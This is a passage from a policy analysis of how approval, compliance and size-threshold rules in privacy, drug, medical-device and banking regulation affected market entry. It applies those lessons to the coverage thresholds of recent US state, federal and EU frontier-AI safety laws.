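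Summaries of this work differ widely. ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) gives a drop of more than 50 percent, which is roughly what the two declines produce when multiplied together. The working paper also estimated that funding for the average country and type of technology fell by $3.38 million a week from a mean of $23.18 million, or about 15 percent. The 2021 journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, added ventures from the rest of the world to the comparison. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* puts its estimate at 36 percent.

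The direction of the effect is more believable than any one estimate of its size. The effect was strongest for newer companies, those that work with data and those that sell to consumers, as one would expect if the law caused it. But the data cover less than a year after the GDPR took effect, when investors may just have been waiting to see how strict it would be. If some of them moved money from Europe to America, comparing the two regions counts that money twice, as a loss in Europe and a gain in America.

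European and American investment could have diverged for reasons unrelated to privacy, which is a weakness of the earlier comparison. To address this, a follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), compared industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the United States, before and after the law. Financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 percent in the data-dependent European industries, relative to the others. The data end in 2019, too early to show whether the companies that missed out on funding would have become serious competitors.

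### Data use in ordinary firms

Demirer and colleagues (revised February 2026) have the cleanest comparison group of these studies. They used a large cloud-computing provider's records to compare firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms in the same industries that operated only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR, the EU firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than the US firms.

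Demirer and colleagues inferred from those choices that the law had made data 22 percent more expensive to use. The increase was smaller for larger firms. The estimate covers only variable costs, so large firms seem to have an advantage in complying even before counting fixed costs.

Production costs, however, rose by only 0.1 percent in manufacturing and 0.6 percent in software, because data make up a small part of what most firms spend. Few firms would close over increases that small. But the estimate leaves out fixed costs such as the data protection officer. The sample also contains only firms that were already steady customers of the cloud provider well before the law took effect, so it can't show what happened to companies that started later or never started.

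At least one study found no short-term effect. According to Demirer and colleagues, Zhuo and co-authors compared how internet networks connect to one another in countries with and without the GDPR and saw no difference. Johnson and colleagues find that unsurprising, since website vendors account for only a modest part of internet traffic.

### What carries over to AI

Jiménez Hernández, one of Demirer's co-authors, points out in a set of slides that the GDPR has no minimum firm size. The law affected more than 20 million firms, and a quarter of the published fines are below €2,000. AI safety laws often exempt small developers, so the GDPR results for apps and start-ups probably overstate what such a law would do to a new AI company, at least until the company grew past the exemption threshold.

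Exempting small developers doesn't remove customers' preference for large suppliers, and might even strengthen it. If a hospital is choosing between a frontier developer with an outside audit and an exempt start-up without one, the start-up has saved the cost of the audit but has no certificate to show the hospital's lawyers. Letting small developers opt in to the same certificate, perhaps at a subsidised price, would help.

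Whether an AI law would also lead customers to favor large vendors depends largely on who is liable. The GDPR can hold a website responsible for what its vendors do, which gives the website a strong reason to avoid unfamiliar ones. If an AI law places duties only on developers, a business that buys from a small developer risks no fine under that law, so the preference for large, well-known developers should be weaker. That preference would grow if legislators made customers responsible for the models they use, or if insurers required certified models.

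The effect would probably also take longer to appear. A website with 14 vendors can drop two of them in an afternoon, but a company that has built its product around a single AI model can't drop that model without replacing it, so a new law might not change its choice of supplier until the contract comes up for renewal. A study of market shares a few weeks after such a law took effect could easily find no effect.

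## How approval rules changed the drug and medical device industries

Drug regulation is the closest precedent for an AI law that requires approval before release, because an American drug company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a company can start selling without approval and face penalties for violations later.

The FDA has reviewed new drugs since 1938, but at first the review was light. Companies had to show that a drug was safe, and if the FDA didn't object within sixty days they could sell it. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. According to Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, companies now had to prove that a drug worked, the FDA gained control over human trials and advertising claims, and companies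 could no longer sell a drug without the FDA's explicit approval. The average review time rose from seven months in 1962 to twenty-seven months after 1967.

Proving that a drug works takes extensive trials, and a company can't recover what it spends on them if the drug fails. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of developing a new drug rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972. By 1976 the cost was about $24 million, according to the Cato Institute.

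Drugs also failed more often. In the 1950s about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market, but after 1962 fewer than one in ten did. At the old rate, a company testing five drugs had about an 87 percent chance of at least one success, if the drugs' outcomes were independent. At one in ten, it would need to test about twenty for the same chance. So the amendments raised both the cost of each product and the number a company had to test to be reasonably sure of surviving.

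### Why fewer new drugs appeared

Between 1957 and 1961, 233 new chemical entities (drugs made from a compound new to the market) went on sale in the United States. Between 1967 and 1971, 76 did. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the amendments for the entire fall. He estimated how the supply of new drugs had responded to demand from 1948 to 1962, used that relationship to predict the number of new drugs in the following years, and attributed the whole difference between the predicted and actual numbers to the amendments.

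Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, reports the conclusion that the amendments halved the number of new drugs each year, doubled the cost of developing one, and imposed a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

A weakness of this method is that the gap also reflects anything else that changed after 1962. The FDA's commissioner argued that researchers had already found the easier drugs. Thalidomide had made doctors and drug companies more cautious, and advances in toxicology might have led companies to do more testing anyway. The FDA also argued that important drugs were still arriving and only minor ones had disappeared. Peltzman's evidence doesn't support that, since experts rated fewer than 10 percent of new drugs ineffective both before and after 1962. But many of the older drugs had never been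 properly tested for efficacy, so the experts may have rated them too generously.

Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the law's effect from other explanations. British companies worked with the same science and had been through the same thalidomide scandal, but they didn't have to prove efficacy until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Allowing for the British decline, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that American regulation had multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for somewhat more than a third of the total increase.

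Britain's later experience fits this estimate. After Britain tightened its rules in 1971, its research productivity fell by 58 percent, compared with 26 percent in the United States. But the British figures include only two years before 1962, and two unusually good years would distort the comparison. A rough doubling of costs is believable, but Peltzman's claim that the law explains the whole fall in new drugs is much harder to defend.

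### Which companies kept introducing drugs

*Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (Grabowski and Vernon, 1977) showed that the higher cost changed which companies introduced new drugs. In the table, "early sales" means a new drug's sales in its first three full years.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies introducing at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
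| Early sales of new drugs | $1,220 million | $739 million | $727 million |
| Four largest companies' share of early sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The number of companies fell partly because there were fewer drugs, and 76 drugs will usually come from fewer companies than 233. The four largest companies' share of early sales is better evidence of concentration. Their early sales rose from about $293 million to $354 million, while all other companies' early sales fell by 60 percent. Inflation might explain the increase, but not the other companies' decline. With so few drugs, though, one or two big sellers could have changed the last period's figures substantially.

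Established drug companies became more entrenched, though market shares alone don't show this because the four largest companies had about a quarter of total drug sales throughout. Early sales of new drugs equalled 20 percent of the market in the first period but only 5.5 percent in the last, so a challenger with a new product was much less likely to displace an established company.

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared the FDA's effect on small and large companies, again using British trends to isolate that effect. Thomas measured size by research spending and found "devastating reductions in research productivity" at smaller American companies. The largest companies had only moderate productivity losses and apparently gained overall, because weaker competition increased their sales. Ryan's simulation of the cement industry had a similar result for the larger incumbent.

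Large companies could also earn money abroad while they waited for the FDA. Of the 57 American-discovered drugs launched in Britain in 1960–62, 38 had gone on sale in the United States first. Of the 28 launched in Britain in 1972–74, 18 reached the United States later or hadn't reached it at all. A small company could license its drug to a foreign seller, but Grabowski and Vernon point out that having to find a partner and negotiate terms reduces the gain.

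### Small inventors and large sellers

Small companies still invent many drugs. *Consolidation and Competition* (Kettler, 2001) described how mergers were creating a few global companies, while many new biotechnology companies had entered the industry over the previous fifteen years to specialise in discovering drugs and testing them before human trials.

The two trends fit together because the early work is comparatively cheap. A small company can find a promising compound, patent it and gather enough evidence to interest a buyer. It then sells or licenses the compound to a large company, which can pay for the trials, knows how to deal with the FDA and already has a sales force. The large company can also spread the risk over many drugs, so a one-in-ten chance of success is worth more to it than to a company that would go bankrupt if the drug failed.

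New companies can therefore keep entering drug discovery even as the later stages become more concentrated. Counting the companies that bring drugs to market, as Grabowski and Vernon did, may understate how many are inventing them. But if only a few companies can afford the trials, they can bargain down the price of an invention or leave it undeveloped, and an inventor that sells itself to an incumbent won't overtake it. Some inventors can keep control by hiring contract research organisations, which run trials for other companies, if they can raise the money.

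Frontier AI has no close equivalent to a biotechnology company handing over a molecule to another company before anyone pays for the expensive trials. An AI developer must pay the huge cost of training before it has a frontier model to submit for approval. A small AI company could sell a new training method instead, but a method is harder to own than a molecule, and a large developer that understands it may be able to use it without paying.

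AI companies divide the work differently. Many start-ups, for example, build products on models that other companies have trained, and they could survive an approval rule that applied only to those models. They would add competition in applications but not in frontier development, so the number of start-ups would be a poor way to judge whether new companies could still develop frontier models.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for devices

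Medical devices provide better evidence, because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some kinds of device and left the rules for similar kinds unchanged. It sorts devices into three classes. A high-risk Class III device generally needs approval based on clinical evidence, at an average cost of $75 million. A Class II device usually needs only to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which costs $24 million on average and delays the product by ten months. For most Class I devices, registering the factory is enough. The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies, cited in *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025).

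Rogers compared reclassified devices with several groups that the FDA had not reclassified at the time, including similar devices and ones that it reclassified years later. The groups followed similar trends before the changes. The main results for moves from Class III to Class II come from 12 kinds of device that the FDA reclassified on its own initiative, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses.

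Patents and new products for these devices increased by at least 140 percent. The number of first-time companies applying to sell them rose by 600 percent, but only from one per decade to about seven for a typical kind of device. Established companies also entered these markets in greater numbers.

Companies with the least experience with the FDA submitted about 850 percent more new devices, while those with the most submitted about 50 percent more. The newcomers also seemed to be independent of incumbents. Of 20 new spinal-implant makers that Rogers checked, one was a subsidiary, and other companies bought only two over the next 13 years.

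Moving devices from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on entry, increasing the number of new companies filing patents by 72 percent. The prices of outpatient procedures using those devices fell by 32 percent when Rogers used a language model to link devices to procedures, but by only about 13 percent when professional medical coders made the links. Rogers found no clear change in prices after moves from Class III to Class II.

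### Safety after the change

After devices moved from Class III to Class II, reports of serious harm didn't change consistently, but Rogers's preferred estimate suggests that hospitalisations rose. After devices moved from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 percent.

Rogers attributes this improvement to lawsuits. Complying with FDA requirements had given manufacturers a defence in court, and they lost it when their devices moved to Class I. Safety improved most at large companies, which had the most to lose in court. Small companies improved less and more often went bankrupt when patients sued. In 2015 the FDA relaxed its rules for another set of devices whose makers had already lost the defence, and those devices didn't become safer. An AI approval law that shielded approved developers from lawsuits could therefore give them, especially the largest, less reason to be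 careful.

The results are much less informative about unfamiliar technology. The FDA chose devices it considered safe enough for lighter rules, and Rogers found that the effects on safety depended on a device's age. Moving a device from Class III to Class II tended to increase harm if the device was less than about 30 years old and reduce it if the device was older. For moves to Class I, the dividing line was about 63 years. These ages are rough, since the link with age was weaker under another measure of harm.

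The device evidence supports the warning that approval discourages new companies, but it doesn't show that AI would be safe without approval. Frontier AI models are far newer than those devices, and their makers are still discovering how they fail. The evidence also suggests writing a review date into the law. The FDA took nearly a decade to reclassify soft contact lenses, and more than 80 percent of the device types still in Class III are over 30 years old.

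### What approval tells buyers

The device results are evidence against an argument Rogers attributes to Carpenter and colleagues, that approval helps unknown companies by winning buyers' trust. If that benefit had outweighed the cost of approval, lighter rules should have reduced entry. The argument could still hold for new technology, which buyers have less experience with.

Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied how much buyers learn from strict testing by comparing American and European rules for cardiac stents, small devices that treat blocked arteries. According to their summary published by LSE, the United States required a large randomised trial, while Europe often accepted laboratory tests or a small trial with no control group. They found patterns consistent with valuable learning from the stricter American tests, which suggests that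 such trials can help doctors choose stents even if they also keep a competitor out. They weighed this benefit against the cost of entry and the products that arrived late or never arrived.

The first company to offer a new kind of product may bear extra costs while the regulator learns how to evaluate it. Stern (2017) studied thirty years of FDA data and found that a novel medical device spent about 34 percent longer in the approval process than the first device to follow it, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. This cost the pioneer about 7 percent of the product's expected lifetime revenue. As a result, smaller companies were less likely to go first.

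This kind of delay doesn't always protect incumbents. If the leading AI developer is the first to submit a new kind of model, its rivals may win approval faster once the regulator knows what to test. Stern suggests that publishing guidelines promptly would reduce the uncertainty, which would also help a small company with a new idea.

### Fees for generic drugs

Makers of generic drugs, the cheap copies sold after a patent expires, don't have to repeat the original trials, but Congress has required them to pay fees to the FDA since 2012. Before the fees, a typical application took about 31 months and more than 2,500 were waiting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generic Drugs and GDUFA Reauthorization*. The industry agreed to pay about $300 million a year in return for faster reviews.

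*The generic drug user fee amendments* (Berndt, Conti and Murphy, 2018) explains how user fees for generic drugs favoured large manufacturers. About 70 percent of the money came from annual charges on factories, which didn't depend on how much a factory produced. In 2017 an American factory making finished drugs owed $258,646, even if it had made no generics that year. That is about 5 percent of revenue for a factory with $5 million in sales.

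Berndt, Conti and Murphy (2017), in *The Landscape of US Generic Prescription Drug Markets, 2004-2016*, found that the number of suppliers fell, particularly after 2010 and 2012, as more companies left and fewer entered, and that prices rose. They also found that the typical generic drug had only about two manufacturers, and about 40 percent of drugs had just one.

It is unclear how much of this the fees caused. The 2010 health insurance reform had changed demand, generic manufacturers were merging, and FDA inspectors had found serious problems at many factories. Between 2013 and 2017, the number of American factories fell by 20 percent and the number of foreign ones by 7 percent. The fees can't explain why the American decline was larger, since foreign factories paid $15,000 more each. The fees also paid for work on the backlog of applications, and a shorter wait for approval makes it easier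 for companies to enter the market.

Congress redesigned the fees in 2017, partly to lower these barriers. More companies entered afterwards and prices fell, but the FDA was also running a separate campaign to increase generic competition. The FDA expected the redesign to lead some companies to withdraw applications to reduce a new annual fee, according to Pink Sheet's *Generic User Fee Hikes Could Disrupt US FDA Drug Pricing Campaign*.

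### Fee waivers and orphan drugs

For new brand-name drugs, the FDA can waive fees for a small company's first application and for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases. In 2011 the waiver was worth up to $1,542,000 per application, which is useful to a start-up but small compared with the cost of developing a drug. Even the 1976 estimate of that cost, $24 million, is roughly $95 million in 2011 prices, and the waiver would have covered less than 2 percent of it. Berndt and colleagues describe the waivers but don't measure how many companies they helped to enter.

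The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offers more than a fee waiver. It gives companies a tax credit for part of their trial costs and, after approval, seven years in which the FDA generally won't approve the same drug from a competitor for the same disease. The tax credit reduces the largest expense, and the exclusive period makes the remaining expense easier to justify, though it also keeps some competitors out. An AI law that waived the application fee for small developers but left them to pay for testing would, like the FDA's fee waiver, make only a limited difference.

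## How regulation changed entry and size in banking

A bank needs approval only once, to open, whereas a drug company needs it for every product. Supervisors then oversee the bank for as long as it exists. It files regular reports, and examiners inspect its books and judge its management. It must also hold enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose money.

Much of the work of complying with regulation is the same for a small bank as for a large one. A bank that makes fifty mortgages a year still needs someone who knows the mortgage rules. Capital requirements mostly grow with lending, but founders have to raise a minimum before they make the first loan. *Where Are All the New Banks* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) reports that Georgia requires $3 million and New Jersey $6 million, and that a bank in New York City may need more than $30 million.

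Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. It created a consumer protection bureau, which wrote new rules for mortgage lending. The act also imposed extra duties on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and heavier ones on banks with more than $50 billion.

### Compliance costs at small and large banks

Dahl, Meyer and Neely, in the St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016), used a survey in which 469 community banks reported their compliance spending for 2014. On average, banks with less than $100 million in assets spent $163,800, or 8.7 percent of their expenses other than interest, while banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets spent $1.8 million, or 2.9 percent.

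By these averages, the larger banks had about 33 times the expenses of the smallest but only 11 times the compliance costs. A fixed cost of about $113,000 per bank plus 2.7 percent of expenses would match the average compliance costs of both groups. The fixed part would then make up more than two-thirds of the smallest banks' compliance costs and only 6 percent of the larger banks'. Two averages aren't enough to establish that costs divide this way, but $113,000 is plausible because it is roughly one or two salaries, and staff accounted for over 60 percent of compliance spending at banks of every size.

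The St. Louis Fed economists checked confidential ratings from bank examiners and found no sign that large banks' proportionally lower compliance spending reflected worse compliance. If anything, larger banks were more likely to have the top rating for management. The economists could not check whether small banks had exaggerated their costs in the hope of lighter rules.

Small banks have continued to spend a larger share of their budgets on compliance than larger banks, though the gap varies. In surveys by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) from 2014 to 2016, compliance made up nearly 10 percent of non-interest expenses at the smallest banks and just over 5 percent at the largest community banks (CSBS, *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*). Siems (2025), a CSBS economist, analysed the responses from 2015 to 2024. The smallest banks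 attributed about 11 to 15.5 percent of their payroll to compliance, and the largest 6 to 10 percent (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

In the 2025 survey, community bankers attributed more than a third of their accounting and auditing costs and slightly over a quarter of their consulting costs to compliance, though CSBS (2025) gives no breakdown by bank size alongside these figures. In CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026), however, they named interest margins and deposit growth, not regulation, as the top two external risks.

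### Why new banks stopped opening

After 2010, almost no new banks opened in the United States, whereas an average of more than 130 a year had opened between 1976 and 2009. Adams and Gramlich, in a paper updated in 2016, counted four in total from 2010 to 2015. McCord, Prescott and Sablik (2015), in *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession*, counted about three a year, with none in 2012 and one in 2013, the Bank of Bird-in-Hand in Pennsylvania.

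The number of commercial banks fell by 14 percent, or more than 800, between 2007 and 2013. McCord and Prescott (2014), in *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry*, found that banks left the industry, through failure or acquisition, at about the same rate as before the crisis, but hardly any new banks replaced them. This lack of entry accounted for about two-thirds of the decline. The paper compares the industry with its own past, so it shows that entry collapsed but does not explain why.

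Some politicians blamed regulation for how few new banks were opening, as Senator Pat Toomey did at Janet Yellen's 2013 confirmation hearing to lead the Federal Reserve. To test this claim, Adams and Gramlich had to compare the number of banks that opened after the crisis with the number that would have opened in the same weak economy under the old rules.

They estimated how the number of new banks in each county and year depended on interest rates, local conditions such as population and income, and which banking laws Congress had passed. Their model treats each law as fully in effect from the time it passed onward. They could then predict how many new banks there would be if only the economic conditions changed, or only the 2010 law.

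| | 2010 switch off | 2010 switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Economic conditions of 2006 | 136 new banks | 9 new banks |
| Economic conditions of 2013 | 34 new banks | about 2 new banks |

Worse economic conditions alone reduce the number of new banks by 75 percent, and the switch alone reduces it by 94 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because both can deter the same founder. Adams and Gramlich assume the effects multiply, so the last cell is about two (a quarter of 136 is 34, and 6 percent of 34 is about two).

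So entry would have fallen steeply even without new rules. Regulation may still have contributed, but the switch can't isolate its effect because it also captures other changes around 2010 that the model omits, including investors' greater caution about banks. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from 0 to 93 percent of the decline.

The 75 percent figure also depends on how the model treats interest rates. Low rates hurt new banks more than established ones, which still have older loans earning higher rates. But rates had never been so close to zero in the earlier data. The main version of the model uses the logarithm of the rate, so a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 percent has the same estimated effect as a fall from 10 to 5 percent. When Adams and Gramlich assumed a straight-line relationship instead, economic conditions explained less than 61 percent of the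 decline.

Other evidence suggests that regulation wasn't the only cause. Established banks' expansion into new areas also fell sharply at about the same time. In 2009 the federal deposit insurer began holding new banks to their original business plans for seven years instead of three, but that rule is unlikely to explain why established banks expanded less. Adams and Gramlich also saw no obvious rise in non-interest expenses as a share of assets, among either new or established banks. By contrast, Hogan and Burns estimated that these expenses rose by $64.5 billion a year across the industry after 2010, and that small banks' salary costs rose disproportionately, according to Rice University's *Bank compliance costs jumped more than $50B a year after Dodd-Frank Act* (2019).

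In 2023 and 2024, the Federal Reserve's main interest rate was back at about its 2006 level, yet new banks were still far scarcer than before the crisis. This suggests that low rates weren't the only obstacle. Regulation might be another, but so could the cost of technology or competition from nonbank lenders.

### What banks give up to stay below a threshold

The average new bank has about $33 million in assets, so Dodd–Frank's heaviest requirements don't apply to it directly. They matter more to medium-sized banks that might grow to rival the largest banks.

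In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) measured the cost of regulatory duties from how banks behaved around the asset thresholds where those duties began. A bank that passed $10 billion in assets had to run yearly stress tests, which simulate how it would fare in a crisis, and set up a risk committee with independent directors. It also came under the new consumer bureau's supervision and faced a limit on debit-card fees. Above $50 billion, it faced stricter capital and liquidity rules and had to write a plan for its own orderly closure.

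A bank that would naturally have $10.2 billion in assets can avoid the first set of duties by shrinking a little. One that would naturally have $15 billion would lose too much business. Somewhere between them is a bank for which shrinking and complying are equally expensive, so the profit it would lose by shrinking reveals the cost of the rules. If *x* is that bank's natural size divided by the threshold, the model gives the cost as a share of yearly profit:

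> cost = 1 − (1 + ln x)/x

Alvero and colleagues inferred the size of that bank from how many banks bunch just below the threshold. For every bank between $9 billion and $10 billion, there were 1.09 banks between $10 billion and $11 billion before Dodd–Frank and 0.42 afterwards. They estimated that the bank with nothing to gain either way would naturally have just under $11 billion, so *x* is about 1.097 and the cost is 0.41 percent of profit. The cost is this low because, in the model, profit changes very little near a bank's best size, so a bank can shrink by 9 percent and lose only 0.4 percent of its profit.

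Crossing $50 billion cost another 0.11 percent. For a bank of that size, the two sets of duties together cost $4.16 million a year, about the pay of 52 compliance officers. Surveys and other estimates of Dodd–Frank's cost had ranged from 0.9 to 9.9 percent of profit. Banks that want lighter rules have a reason to report high costs in surveys, whereas a bank that stays at $9.9 billion to avoid the rules gives up actual business.

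The method relies on assumptions about how many banks of each size there would otherwise be. In its favour, it found no cost at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new rules began, or at either threshold before the law. But it measures only the extra cost of crossing a threshold, not how much small banks spend on the rules that apply to all banks.

When Alvero and colleagues simulated the whole industry, the largest banks' share of assets rose slightly, even though those banks faced the strictest rules. Medium-sized banks limited their growth, and fewer small banks opened. But the effects were tiny. The number of banks fell by 0.18 percent, so the rules account for almost none of the 14 percent decline that McCord and Prescott studied.

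### Raising the threshold

In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold for the stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion, though it let the Federal Reserve apply them to banks above $100 billion. The Fed did so in 2019, but set lighter requirements for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion than for larger ones.

Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, looked for banks bunching just below regulatory size thresholds in data from 2016 to 2023. The bunching faded at $50 billion, and the rate at which banks grew past that size roughly doubled. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. Five banks still crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it, but pandemic deposits and inflation were making all banks larger.

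So the old threshold had discouraged growth, and raising it shifted some of that effect to larger banks. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was one of the banks that crossed $100 billion in assets.

### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

SVB served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. It had invested heavily in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

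On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that day. The failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific.

The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own review, published that April, listed four causes. The bank's managers and directors failed to manage its risks, the Fed's supervisors missed some of the problems, and the supervisors failed to make the bank fix the ones they found. The fourth cause was the relaxation of the rules after 2018, together with a change in how the Fed supervised banks.

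Under the earlier requirements, according to the review, SVB would have had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis. It would have been about 9 percent short of that amount in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. It would also have had to subtract $1.9 billion of unrealised losses from its capital, and its first Fed stress test would have come in 2020 instead of 2024.

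Raising the threshold also delayed closer supervision by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, even as SVB grew quickly. Fed staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. When SVB failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

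Others denied that the 2018 law contributed to SVB's failure. Travis Hill, then vice chairman of the federal deposit insurer, said the law had "nothing to do with it," according to Reg Report's *2019 legislation called blameless in SVB, recent bank failures* (2023). Russo (2023), the Republican chief economist of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, argued that surviving withdrawals of $142 billion in two days would have taken twice the liquidity the old rule required. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry lobbying group, first said SVB would have passed the old liquidity test. It later accepted the Fed's finding of a shortfall but maintained that the bank could easily have fixed it and would have failed anyway, according to HuffPost.

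Russo is probably right about the run itself. Judging from the Fed's figures, full compliance in February 2023 would have required about $80 billion of liquid assets, far less than customers wanted to withdraw. But the argument leaves out how the bank became so fragile. Earlier stress tests and closer supervision might have made it hold safer assets or raise capital before customers panicked, though supervisors had already identified many of the problems without getting them fixed.

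Some of the disagreement is about which decision to blame. SVB would have faced the stricter liquidity and capital rules because it had more than $10 billion of foreign exposure, not because it had passed $50 billion in assets. The 2018 law had also left the Fed free to impose stricter standards on a bank of SVB's size. The law could therefore have mattered less than how the Fed used its discretion. The Fed's inspector general gave the law a much more limited role than the review had, according to slides by the law firm Davis Polk. However, the Fed's head of supervision said the findings reinforced the review.

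The Fed acknowledged that it is hard to divide the blame for a single failure among several causes. But relief would have been a bad bargain even if it caused only a small share of the loss. If the $50 billion duties cost a bank of SVB's size the same 0.11 percent of profit, relief from them saved it roughly $4 million a year. One percent of the insurance fund's loss is $161 million, or about forty years of those savings.

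SVB also grew faster than its supervision tightened. It passed $100 billion in 2021 but had years to prepare for some of the new requirements, and it failed before they took effect. Supervisors hesitated to apply large-bank standards early, and the satisfactory ratings it had earned as a smaller bank made them slower to downgrade it. A threshold that spares growing firms heavy compliance costs can leave them lightly supervised just as they become dangerous. Any AI law with a size threshold would have the same problem. Since 2023, new proposals from bank regulators have tended to cover every bank above $100 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*.

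## Which AI developers the safety laws cover

AI laws mostly set their thresholds by computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, whereas banking law sets them by assets. Some AI laws also test the developer's revenue or spending. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Each law's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The European Union's heavier duties start at 10²⁵, a tenth of that.

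| Law or bill | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports |
| | The same, with revenue above $500 million a year | Published safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California, including the $500 million test | Similar to California's |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations, with a revenue test for the heavier duties | Similar, plus outside audits |
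| EU AI Act | Models above 10²³ operations | Technical documents, copyright policy |
| | Models above 10²⁵, or named by the EU's AI Office | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026: frontier developer | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | The same, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
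| Very large frontier developer | The same, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* points out that SB 53 requires anyone who trains a large enough model to publish a transparency report when releasing it, whatever their revenue. Only the heavier duties are limited to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, though CSIS describes the whole law as limited to them. New York and Illinois also use revenue tests only to decide who has the heavier duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

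The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts a developer's revenue and its AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates (companies under common control). Its $50 million revenue threshold therefore averages about $17 million a year, far below California's figure, but the tier it applies to also requires $1 billion of AI spending. A June discussion draft exempted developers with less than $50 million of revenue from even the lightest duties, but the July text removed that exemption.

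Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so the July figures may not apply to the new version. Hashim and colleagues compare the duties in the revised FRONTIER Act with those in the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, but they don't compare the coverage thresholds. Thresholds would matter more under MONITOR and SAFE AI than under FRONTIER. An exemption from a reporting rule spares a start-up some paperwork, but an exemption from the MONITOR Act's licensing would let it release a model while its larger rivals waited for approval.

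None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Without such a provision, a developer exempt from the federal law might still owe reports to California. A developer that sells in Europe might also be covered by EU law if it trains a model with 10²⁵ operations.

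### Which companies fall in each tier

xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had all passed 10²⁶ training operations by May 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by CSIS, though some published accounts still claim that no model has. About fifteen more models were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the EU's heavier duties, which start at 10²⁵, applied to roughly eighteen models.

CSIS concluded that the state laws would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, which is almost certainly too few. Developers rarely publish how much computation they use, so a count like this can leave out a model because nobody has a good estimate of its computation.

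The number of chips a developer has is a better guide to whether it has trained a model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in 29 days. At the end of 2025, xAI had the equivalent of 620,000 H100s, the fewest of the five large American developers, and could have reached it in under five days. Anthropic would have needed about two and a half days. Anthropic, Google and Meta have very likely all trained a model above the threshold by now.

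All five also pass California's revenue test. OpenAI and Anthropic pass on their own sales, while Google, Meta and xAI can count revenue from the rest of their corporate groups, such as advertising or rocket launches. All five probably belong in the FRONTIER Act's top tier as well. The least certain case is xAI's parent, SpaceX, because the bill counts spending on developing AI but not on running it for customers.

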